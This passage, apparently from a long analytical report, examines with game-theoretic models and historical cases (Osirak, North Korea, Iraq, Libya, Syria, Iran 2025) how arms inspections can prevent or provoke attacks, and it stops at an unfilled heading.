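The left side is what a state loses by attacking a peaceful rival, and the right side is what it gains by not being caught waiting. The inequality is equivalent to requiring the limit on *p* to be above 1/2. In the game at the start of this section, both sides equal 1, so the game is exactly on the boundary between peace and attack. Observers who give any useful warning raise *S*, which moves the game to the peaceful side.

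More weapons make every kind of war worse, which reduces the temptation to attack a peaceful rival. But if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack most, they also make each state more afraid to wait. In the illustration below, *V* is 3.

| Weapons | *F* | *W* | *S* | Limit on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| More destructive, large advantage to the first strike | 1.8 | 1 | −1 | 0.38 |
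| Devastating whoever strikes first | −9 | −10 | −10.5 | 0.96 |

With exact knowledge, peace would be possible in all three rows, but with slight uncertainty peace fails in the second row. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that guns may be destabilising in this way while nuclear weapons deter. They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace, because a much stronger state has little to fear from waiting and a much weaker one gains little by striking first. The weaker state still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive.

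The result for nuclear weapons assumes that it hardly matters who strikes first when arsenals are very large, but it does matter if a surprise attack could destroy bombers on the ground. In Schelling's view, the incentive to strike first depends on how many weapons would survive. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the state has 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. An agreement that limited both sides to a few missiles could therefore be more dangerous than one that allowed many, because a little cheating would be enough for a successful first strike.

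### Open Skies and the 1958 conference

At the 1955 Geneva summit, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union fly over each other's territory to check that neither was preparing to attack. Unlike earlier ideas for aerial inspection, his plan was meant to guard against surprise attack rather than to verify cuts in weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*. FAS's *Open Skies* reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it and that President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989 for NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

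Schelling agreed with the plan's premise that some secrets harm the state that keeps them. A government that is not planning an attack should want its rival to see that. But by 1960 he considered photographs of troop concentrations obsolete as a warning of attack. Missiles had shortened the time available, so observers would have to report suspicious activity within hours, and eventually minutes, without raising too many false alarms. He doubted that inspection alone could do this and suggested combining it with limits on where each side could deploy its forces.

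Inspection could also reveal a moment of weakness. Schelling recalls that hurricane winds once immobilised a very large share of the B-36 bombers on which American retaliation then depended. A rival that knew exactly when this happened would have known it had a few days to strike.

Experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva in November 1958 to discuss surprise attack, but the two sides disagreed about the meeting's purpose. The US government's Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) had prepared for discussions between experts, "not negotiations". The Soviet position, in a Moscow broadcast recorded by the CIA (1958), was that measures against surprise attack were useless without steps towards disarmament. By Schelling's reasoning, some forms of disarmament could make a surprise attack more tempting, so meeting the Soviet condition would not necessarily have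 reduced the danger further.

### Inspection during a crisis

An inspection system can be good at catching a state that is hiding something or at letting an innocent state prove its innocence. Schelling argues that a crisis calls for the second, because two governments about to fight by mistake each want the other to know the truth and have no time to search for hidden forces. For example, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that a meteor on a radar screen might lead one side to send out its bombers, and that the two air fleets might then meet over the Arctic and each conclude that an attack had begun. Each side could turn back safely only if it could see that the other was turning back too.

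Schelling's *Arms Control* (1960) proposes a Special Surveillance Force for times when two states each fear a surprise attack. One side would invite the other's observers to watch its forces, and they would report home at once through channels their own government trusted. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling also recommends giving nuclear test ban inspectors more mobility and better communications than monitoring the ban requires, so that both governments could use them in an emergency. He and Morton Halperin discuss arms control at greater length in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961).

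An ambiguous report from observers can cause the war they were meant to prevent, depending on what a government can do in response to a warning. Suppose that the rival is about to strike in 100 out of 1,000 crises. Observers report preparations for an attack in 80 of those 100 crises, and wrongly report them in 45 of the other 900. After a report, the chance that an attack is coming is 80/125, or 0.64.

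If the state can protect its forces while it waits, it has no reason to strike, because waiting is at least as good whatever the rival does. If it can't protect them, it strikes, because 0.64 is above the limit of 1/2. The table uses the payoffs from the start of the section.

| | Crises that end in war | State's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No observers | 10% | 2.70 |
| Observers, and the state can protect its forces | 10% | 2.78 |
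| Observers, but the state can only strike or wait unprotected | 14.5% | 2.74 |

In the last row, the observers cause 45 wars, yet the state is still better off with them. So a government's wish for observers doesn't prove that they make war less likely.

Shelters and quick-launching aircraft make it safer for a state to receive a warning, but Schelling points out that a state cannot stay on full alert for long. Crews tire and aircraft run out of fuel, so a rival might wait for the planes to land. He suggests using the few days that an alert lasts to negotiate limits on the rival's forces that would make it safe to stand down. The two governments would need to work out beforehand what to propose and how to verify it.

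## Power shifts and the military value of what inspectors see

Even a complete and correct inspection report that both governments believe can leave one of them with a reason to attack. The report may show that its rival will soon be too strong to bargain with, or it may show where the rival is weak. More thorough inspection does not remove the first reason, and it can strengthen the second by revealing more weaknesses.

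### A deal that the rising state would not keep

War is destructive, so two states can normally find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. Rational governments may still fail to reach one because they hide what they know about their own strength or resolve. They may also face a commitment problem. No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so a state will not accept a deal that it expects its rival to break later.

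Suppose states A and B share benefits worth 100 a year, such as the income from a disputed territory. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of these benefits and give the rest to the winner. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, but B is growing stronger, and from next year A's chance will be 0.4. Both governments know all this.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year, and B can expect 16. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 70 and B 30 every year. But next year B could expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year from a war, so it would no longer settle for 30, and A could keep at most 52. Even if B gave up its whole share this year, A would get 100 once and then at most 52 a year. If A values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's, war now is worth 640 to A, while the best peace B can credibly promise is worth 568.

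Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Let *s* be the increase in B's chance of victory and *c* the share of the benefits that war destroys. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, A prefers war when

*s*(1 − *c*) > *c*.

In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. When war destroys a fifth of the benefits, any shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The threshold is about 11 points when war destroys a tenth, and no shift is large enough when it destroys half.

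Powell shows that the advantage of striking first can cause war in the same way. A state that keeps talking instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival. The same inequality applies, with *s* as the difference between a state's chance of victory when it strikes first and its chance when its rival does.

Inspection would not help A in this example, because A already knows everything that inspectors could tell it. Powell argues that learning more can even make war more likely, and illustrates this with the 1930s. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, the top official at the British Foreign Office still thought that Hitler's aims might be limited. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. With better information about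 his aims, it would presumably have reached that view sooner.

Governments rarely know how large a future shift in power will be. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but fewer than in models where states foresee the shift exactly. An inspection report that replaced a vague worry about a rival's growth with a firm forecast could therefore remove some of the restraint that uncertainty provides.

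### When the rival can choose not to grow stronger

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power result from military investments, not economic growth. The threat of war can deter these investments because governments choose whether to make them. Debs and Monteiro show that peace prevails when investment decisions are perfectly transparent. When investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with the result, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

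Suppose that B now receives 20 a year and will grow stronger only if it builds a new weapon. If A is sure to notice the programme at the start, A will attack as soon as B begins it, and B will get 16 a year instead of 20. B therefore builds nothing, and no war occurs. The threat is credible only because the weapon would shift power enough to make war worthwhile for A. A would tolerate a weapon that raised B's chance of victory by 10 percentage points, so the threat of war could not deter B from building it.

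If A might miss the programme, B has more reason to build. B gets 48 a year if it finishes unnoticed and 16 if A catches it. If we ignore the programme's cost and duration, B does better by building unless A's chance of catching it is at least 0.875.

If the chance is lower than that, A may have to act on suspicion. Attacking gives A 64 a year. Not attacking gives it 52 if B is building and 80 if B is not, so an attack gains A 12 a year in the first case and loses it 16 in the second. A therefore does better by attacking when it puts the probability that B is building above 16/28, or about 0.57. If A attacks whenever it is 60% sure, and its judgement is sound, four in ten of those attacks will be against a state that was not building.

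Inspection can prevent war here if it reveals the secret decision in time. If B were becoming stronger because its economy was growing, inspectors would have no such decision to detect.

### How close the weapon is

Even if A is certain that B is building a weapon, A may not need to attack yet. The observer in Bas and Coe's model waits until a weapon seems imminent. In the example, A gets 80 instead of 64 by waiting a year, a gain of 16. If B finishes the weapon unnoticed during that year, A loses 12 a year from then on, which is worth 108 today. So A should wait if the chance that B finishes unnoticed within the year is below 16/108, or about 15%.

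Even when inspectors confirm that a rival has a nuclear weapons programme, their report can postpone an attack if it also shows that the weapon is years away. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain the outcome of most confrontations between a rival seeking nuclear weapons and an observer that might attack it. In their model, the danger of war ends once the rival has the weapon. They prove in their appendix that the observer then offers better terms and the rival accepts them. The pressure to attack is therefore greatest just before the weapon is ready.

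Timely warning from inspectors relieves that pressure, as in the earlier breakout example. If B has a 50% chance of finishing this year but inspectors would warn A in time in 80% of cases, B has only a 10% chance of finishing unnoticed, so A waits.

However, B can now work on the earlier stages without much fear of attack, so better monitoring could encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe conclude that both monitoring and policies meant to delay programmes can have this perverse effect.

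### When inspection itself shifts power

Powell also considers disputes over sources of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Giving up such an asset weakens a state in all later bargaining. A series of small concessions need not lead to war, but a single concession can if it shifts the odds by more than the threshold given above. Admitting inspectors can be a concession of this kind, because what they see may help the other side fight.

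In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspections that reveal cheating can also give the other side a military advantage. In their model, B can invest in arms, and A can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it better terms in return. If B keeps its sites closed, A relies on its own satellites and spies. If B opens them, A is more likely to detect an investment but may also do better in a war. For example, inspectors might recruit informants or learn where to aim.

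A deal has to satisfy two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter B from arming in secret, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Let *t* be the probability that A detects an investment, *λ* the probability that the investment succeeds within a year, *k* its cost, and *δ* the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. B complies if

*δ*[*λ* + *t*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*N* − *P*) − *k*.

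*N* is what being armed is worth to B, *P* is what B gets if A punishes it, and *S* is the total that both sides save by keeping the deal instead of carrying out the punishment. The left side is the reward for compliance that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

The security requirement is that A not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. A division of the benefits that remain from next year on can satisfy both states only if those benefits at least equal what A could get by attacking an open B plus what B could get by shutting out the inspectors and arming.

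No level of monitoring works if deterring B requires a higher detection probability than is safe for B. To see when this happens, suppose that an investment costs B 10 a year and has an even chance of success each year, and that A's own intelligence would detect it with probability 0.3. The other numbers are the same as in the first example. The table shows the results if each 10-point increase in the detection probability also raises A's chance of winning a war.

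| Rise in A's chance of victory per 10 points of detection | Lowest detection that deters B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.5 points | 0.54 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 point | 0.61 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 2 points | Not even 1.00 is enough | 0.62 | No |

The detection needed rises from row to row because a stronger A has less reason to offer B good terms, so B has less to lose by cheating. In the last row, both states would be better off with a deal, but A attacks because they cannot find one that both would keep.

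Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible if inspection gives A no military advantage, however tempted B is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would notice cheating at once and could respond as well as if there had never been a deal, so it would risk nothing by agreeing to one. Monitoring never has to be perfect, though, because B also gains from the deal. In an appendix, they show that their main results still hold if both states can arm.

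The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look for and what else is nearby. A plant that makes fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, is large and hard to disguise, and a country has few of them. Turning that material into a weapon is a small operation that could take place at any of many military bases. Verifying a ban on this step would require much more intrusive visits to much more sensitive places.

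### Evidence from arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the monitoring each agreement would have required. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could detect cheating without inspections. Aircraft factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production, and conscript armies could expand just as fast, so France insisted on inspections.

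Britain refused inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low some of its stocks of war material had fallen, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried about what their enemies would learn, and also that France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The superpowers faced the same choice in the Cold War. Eisenhower's Open Skies plan was a way to calm fears of surprise attack, but it also offered the United States a large intelligence gain. War on the Rocks notes that Soviet security depended partly on hiding how weak the country was. According to Coe and Vaynman, talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because each side could by then count missile silos by satellite instead of visiting them.

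Satellites could not keep track of the mobile missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States at first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the two sides reached agreement.

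Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow it. They calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but there are only a few, and much of the evidence consists of the reasons officials gave for refusing inspection. Such reasons can be wrong or self-serving, and Soviet leaders decided that their generals' reasons were.

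The cases are also better evidence about arms races than about attacks. The model treats an attack and a decision to arm in response as equivalent, since both are costly ways for A to protect its position. Britain in 1932 feared losing an ally's confidence, and the superpowers feared losing technical secrets. Of these governments, only Iraq's expected inspection to help an enemy remove it. So the evidence that states refuse inspection for military reasons is fairly good, but it does not show how often inspection makes an attack more likely.

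### Reassurance, confirmation and targets

A report from inspectors can lower A's suspicion, confirm it, or give A information that helps it fight more effectively. The table uses the earlier case in which B receives 20 a year and A's strike threshold is 0.57. A initially thinks there is a 60% chance that B is building. To keep the example simple, A also thinks this is its last chance to act.

| Inspectors' report | A's suspicion | A's strike threshold | Does A attack? |
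|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.60 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Reassures A | 0.35 | 0.57 | No |
| Confirms the threat | 0.95 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Reassures A but raises its chance of victory from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.29 | Yes |

In the last row, A attacks even though the report makes it much less suspicious. With a 0.9 chance of victory, A can expect 72 a year from a war instead of 64. That increases its gain from attacking a builder from 12 to 20 and halves its loss from attacking an innocent state from 16 to 8. In the first section's example, better knowledge of targets only increased the gain from destroying a real programme. Here it also reduces the loss from attacking an innocent state, because A is more likely to win whether or not B was building.

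A large enough military advantage can make suspicion irrelevant. If a deal gave B 30 a year and A 70, A would do better by attacking once its chance of victory rose above 0.875, even if inspectors had proved that B was innocent.

A report confirming the threat makes no difference in the third row, because A would have attacked without it. The report matters when A was below its threshold for attacking before receiving it. Even then, if A can wait, the report should lead to an attack only if the weapon is close to completion.

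### Reassuring a rival without helping it to attack

States can try to let inspectors answer one question without showing them much else. Under managed access, the host and the inspectors agree on ways to protect unrelated secrets, such as covering equipment or restricting which rooms inspectors enter. The INF sensor followed the same principle. In the table of possible deals, halving the military value of what inspectors see moves the two states from the last row to the one above it, where a detection probability of 0.61 is enough.

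Managed access will often make violations easier to hide as well. The INF negotiators knew that the Soviet Union would be able to conceal some violations, and they accepted this because the remaining checks were good enough. But a cheating state can also claim that a room contains unrelated secrets, so inspectors need another way to check whatever they are not allowed to see.

A third party could inspect the sites and tell A only whether B is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would in principle remove the trade-off. In practice, A must trust the inspectors to report any cheating they find, and B must trust them to keep everything else secret. B may also fear that A's spies will join the inspection team, as American spies reportedly did in Iraq.

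Limiting what inspectors report can also weaken deterrence. If they announce a violation but not its location, A may be unable to strike the programme, so the threat of a strike does less to deter B from starting a programme in the first place. An agreement could instead release the details only after a violation, so that a compliant state would expose very little. But a false alarm would then reveal an innocent state's sites just when its rival was most inclined to attack them.

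Negotiators can also exclude the most sensitive places from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that Iran might have found a more transparent deal too dangerous and that imperfect monitoring may be enough.

Physical limits lengthen B's breakout time by requiring it to give up material or equipment it would need for a weapon, so A can rely on less intrusive monitoring. If such limits reduced B's chance of success from 50% to 40% a year, any detection probability between about 0.32 and 0.82 would support a deal in the last row of the table of possible deals, where previously no level of monitoring worked. The large effect of this small change depends on the numbers chosen, but in the model, slower arming generally reduces the need for transparency.

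These limits can harm the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states do not want to restrict valuable civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman give an extreme example from the interwar years, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have made it much harder to equip an army in secret but would also have deprived civilians of cars and lorries.

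Physical limits, unlike changes to what inspectors see or report, can also help when a rival is visibly growing stronger. In the first example, B's chance of victory was about to rise by 40 percentage points, and A preferred war. If an agreement capped the rise at 20 points, A would prefer peace, even if it expected B to use all of its new strength in later bargaining.

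## The historical record of inspected and uninspected states

IAEA inspectors had access to Iraq's Osirak reactor when Israel bombed it in 1981. They had visited Iran's enrichment plants less than four weeks before Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. The inspectors had not reported an active weapons programme in either case. In other crises, a state opened its sites or gave up its weapons and was not attacked, though this was rarely the only reason.

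| Case | What inspectors could see | What they reported | What the potential attacker believed | What it did | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | The reactor and its fuel | No fuel missing | Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs | Israel bombed it | Iraq then enriched uranium in secret |
| North Korea, 1992–94 | Declared plants, but not two suspected waste sites | False plutonium accounts | North Korea might have one or two bombs | The US planned a strike, then made a deal | A nuclear test in 2006 |
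| Iraq, 2002–03 | Almost any site they asked for | No revived programme, but gaps in the records | Iraq was hiding weapons | A US-led coalition invaded | No stockpiles, only old munitions |
| Libya, 2003 | Declared sites only | Nothing about the secret programme | Libya was buying enrichment equipment | The US and Britain negotiated | A programme at an early stage |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Nothing | Nothing | Syria had almost finished a reactor | Israel bombed it | Very likely a reactor |
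| Syria, 2013 | The site of a chemical attack | Use of sarin | Syria's government was responsible | The US announced a strike, then accepted disarmament | Syria had not declared everything |
| Iran, 2025 | Declared plants and uranium, but not centrifuge workshops | No credible sign of a current weapons programme | Iran was close to a bomb | Israel and the US bombed its plants | Nobody outside Iran could account for the uranium |

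### Osirak and al-Kibar

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounts for nuclear material. At their last visit before the attack, in January 1981, inspectors found all of Osirak's fuel in place. Israel did not claim that any was missing, but it expected Iraq to make plutonium once the reactor was running. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that bombing a running reactor would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Inspectors could account for the fuel but could not establish what Iraq would do with the reactor years later, so the case fits the models in which an attacker fears a future shift in power.

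Israel held an election three weeks after the strike, and critics accused Begin of attacking to win votes. His cabinet had approved an attack in principle the previous October, so the election may better explain when Israel attacked than why it decided to.

The raid destroyed the reactor and, by Jelnov and colleagues' count, killed 11 people. Historians disagree about what else it achieved. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has worked with Iraqi records, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. In her account, Iraq had no organised weapons programme until the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. That programme enriched uranium rather than making plutonium. Inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared sites during the 1980s and did not discover it, although some of the work took place at the same research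 centre as Osirak. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Syria never declared its reactor at al-Kibar, so inspectors had nothing to report. Israel learned about it from its own intelligence, including photographs taken inside the building, and showed the evidence to Washington in 2007. American officials agreed that it was a reactor but were much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor and proposed instead to expose it and demand inspections. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, expected Syria to stall until the reactor was running, and Israel destroyed it that September.

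Israel and the United States had much the same evidence but reached different decisions, which suggests that they had different thresholds for striking. A Syrian bomb would have endangered Israel far more than the United States, while Washington, already fighting in Iraq, had more to lose from another war based on disputed intelligence. A rival explanation is that Israel wanted to restore its reputation for military strength after its inconclusive 2006 war in Lebanon.

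Syria cleared the site and put up a new building before it let inspectors visit in 2008. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Syria is not known to have built another. It had relied on North Korean help, whereas Iraq after 1981 had its own scientists and a great deal of oil money. This may be why the strike on Syria seems to have ended its programme and the strike on Iraq did not.

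### An alarm without a strike in North Korea

IAEA inspectors began work in North Korea in 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb requires, in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs then showed two sites where North Korea might have hidden the waste. The IAEA asked to visit them in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

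Inspection had worked well for detection, and it started the crisis with North Korea. American intelligence judged it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs. In May 1994 North Korea began removing some 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which destroyed evidence of the reactor's history and gave the country material for several more bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to strike the site.

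William Perry, then the US defence secretary, later wrote that he had been confident a strike would destroy the reactor. He also expected that it could start a war with enormous casualties. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and South Korea's government opposed an attack. Even if the alarm was true, a successful strike could lead to a disastrous war, so the gain that enters the strike threshold was much smaller than the destruction of the reactor alone would suggest. Alliance politics and North Korea's conventional forces therefore explain the restraint at least as well as inspection does.

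Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and opened the way to a deal that October. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal resembles the model versions in which the attacker compensates a reluctant state for allowing inspection. But the two waste sites stayed closed to inspectors, who never established how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992.

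The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under inspection. Inspectors soon uncovered Iraq's secret enrichment programme. That summer, Iraq also destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without telling the inspectors or keeping proper records. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years.

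When the new UN inspection body, UNMOVIC, began work in late November 2002, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. According to its report of May 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in less than four months at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. It found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes and no significant quantities of banned weapons. It did find a few empty chemical warheads, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The IAEA, which handled nuclear questions, had carried out 218 inspections by early March 2003 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

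UNMOVIC also reported that Iraq had not accounted for all of the anthrax and nerve agent it had once made. American officials treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons. The invasion began two days after the inspectors left. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The only chemical weapons the team found were munitions from before the Gulf War.

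Inspectors in Iraq found almost nothing of importance at the sites that foreign intelligence agencies had suggested. Those visits tested the attacker's own evidence, so finding so little should have lowered American suspicion more than clean results from known sites, which an attacker can reasonably discount if it fears hidden ones.

Regime change is the main rival explanation. It had been official American policy since 1998, and a finding that Iraq had no banned weapons would have done little to dissuade a government that wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. Jelnov and colleagues summarise a third account, from Debs and Monteiro, in which Iraq could not commit itself to staying disarmed and Washington could not be certain that Iraq was not building weapons. If so, even a perfect inspection report in March 2003 would only have delayed the war.

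Saddam's behaviour can also be read in several ways. Jelnov and colleagues point out that many people in his own ruling circle thought he had the weapons. They argue that revealing the truth would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world, and that he feared it would encourage Iran and Israel to attack. The Iraq Survey Group, drawing on interrogations of Saddam and his officials, similarly reported that he wanted Iran to remain unsure, which is the deterrence by doubt that Baliga and Sjöström model.

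Braut-Hegghammer disputes this in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which uses Iraqi records and recordings of leadership meetings. She finds little sign of a deliberate policy of ambiguity. The regime had lied to inspectors in 1991, and every later admission showed that its earlier declarations were false. Its leaders could not tell whether confessing would end sanctions or bring more punishment. They also struggled to control their subordinates. When ordered to cooperate, officials and scientists were often afraid to hand over documents or contradict their earlier statements, so Iraq still appeared to be hiding weapons after it had none.

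Records made at the time are better evidence of motives than a prisoner's testimony, although the surviving Iraqi archive has gaps. In the models, a state without a weapon can prove it by admitting inspectors. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, this leaves out an important difficulty, because Iraq gave inspectors access to most sites and still could not prove what it had destroyed twelve years earlier. A state in that position would need credible protection from punishment for past violations, and making inspection less burdensome would not help it much.

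### Disarming under pressure in Libya and Syria

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors had visited its declared sites for years without finding the nuclear weapons programme. British and American agencies had discovered it by penetrating the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and in October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Once Libya let inspectors in, they found that the programme had produced no enriched uranium, although Libya had acquired drawings of a bomb.

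Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had reason to fear an attack when secret talks with Britain and the United States began, around the time of the invasion of Iraq. He also wanted an end to sanctions, and Libyan officials had first offered to discuss chemical weapons in 1999. No government had announced a strike on Libya, so nobody can say that opening the country to inspection prevented one.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had disarmed eight years earlier. NATO intervened because of his attacks on civilians, and his disarmament had not bound anyone to leave him in power. This is the commitment problem in Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a big power cannot promise to leave an unarmed rival alone. North Korea's government said that Libya had been foolish to disarm.

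Syria in 2013 is the clearest case of a state that opened itself to inspection while a strike was pending. In August a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and President Obama said he had decided to strike Syrian government targets and would ask Congress for approval. In September Russia proposed that Syria avoid the strike by surrendering its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014 inspectors had overseen the removal of all the declared chemicals from the country.

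Jelnov and colleagues present President Assad's decision as that of a low-cost type, for whom disarming was unpleasant but less so than what he expected if he refused. The case fits their model only loosely. The suspect in the model proves that it has no weapon, while Assad had a large arsenal and gave it up, and the planned strike was meant to punish the use of weapons Syria already had. The strike might not have happened anyway, since the British parliament had voted against taking part and Congress seemed likely to do the same.

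The inspectors never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after another sarin attack in April 2017, which a UN-backed investigation later blamed on the government. It struck again in 2018, with Britain and France. The surrender removed a large arsenal and protected the government for more than three years, until it used chemicals it should have given up.

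### Iran under the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its enrichment and accept unusually close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA began to verify the limits in January 2016. Inspectors could ask for daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, monitor stored centrifuges and track the production of centrifuge parts. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit sites a state has not declared as nuclear.

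Nobody attacked Iran's nuclear plants while these arrangements were in force. Jelnov and colleagues treat Iran at this stage as a state that had fairly little to lose by accepting inspection, because refusal would have meant continued sanctions and perhaps unrest. A rival explanation for the absence of attacks is that the United States, which had negotiated the deal, would have opposed an Israeli strike whatever the inspectors found.

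President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected to the deal itself, which let some limits expire and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran had opened its sites and complied, but it lost most of the economic reward. The models assume that the attacker leaves an open state in peace, and they barely address the case where the attacker keeps the peace but withdraws the economic reward.

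According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began to abandon its commitments exactly a year after the withdrawal. In February 2021 it stopped observing them altogether and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it had the agency's surveillance equipment removed. Ordinary NPT inspections of declared plants continued, but the IAEA wrote that it would never be able to reconstruct what had happened to Iran's centrifuge parts in the meantime.

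### What inspectors knew in June 2025

Inspectors had excellent information about some parts of the programme just before the strikes. They visited Natanz and Fordow on 27 and 28 May and counted the groups of centrifuges in operation. The IAEA estimated that on 17 May Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, an increase of 133.8 kg in 14 weeks. By the agency's standard, about 42 kg is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran was adding roughly one bomb's worth a month.

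Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had reached 440.9 kg when the bombing began. The IAEA later reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Iran was therefore largely right when it told the agency that this uranium was fully under monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* likewise notes that all of Iran's known enrichment remained under safeguards.

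The agency knew far less about what might exist elsewhere. It had found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, and it concluded in May that the sites had been part of a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* reports that the same assessment found "no credible indications" of a current programme of that kind. American intelligence agencies agreed with that finding.

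On 9 June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's Board of Governors that Iran had failed to answer questions credibly and had tried to clean up the three places. He said he could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful (IAEA, 2025). In an interview later that month, he said that inspectors had not seen a weapons programme but that Iran had left very important questions open (TASS, *IAEA experts saw no signs of creating nuclear weapons by Iran*).

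On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the visit never took place.

### Why inspected sites came under attack

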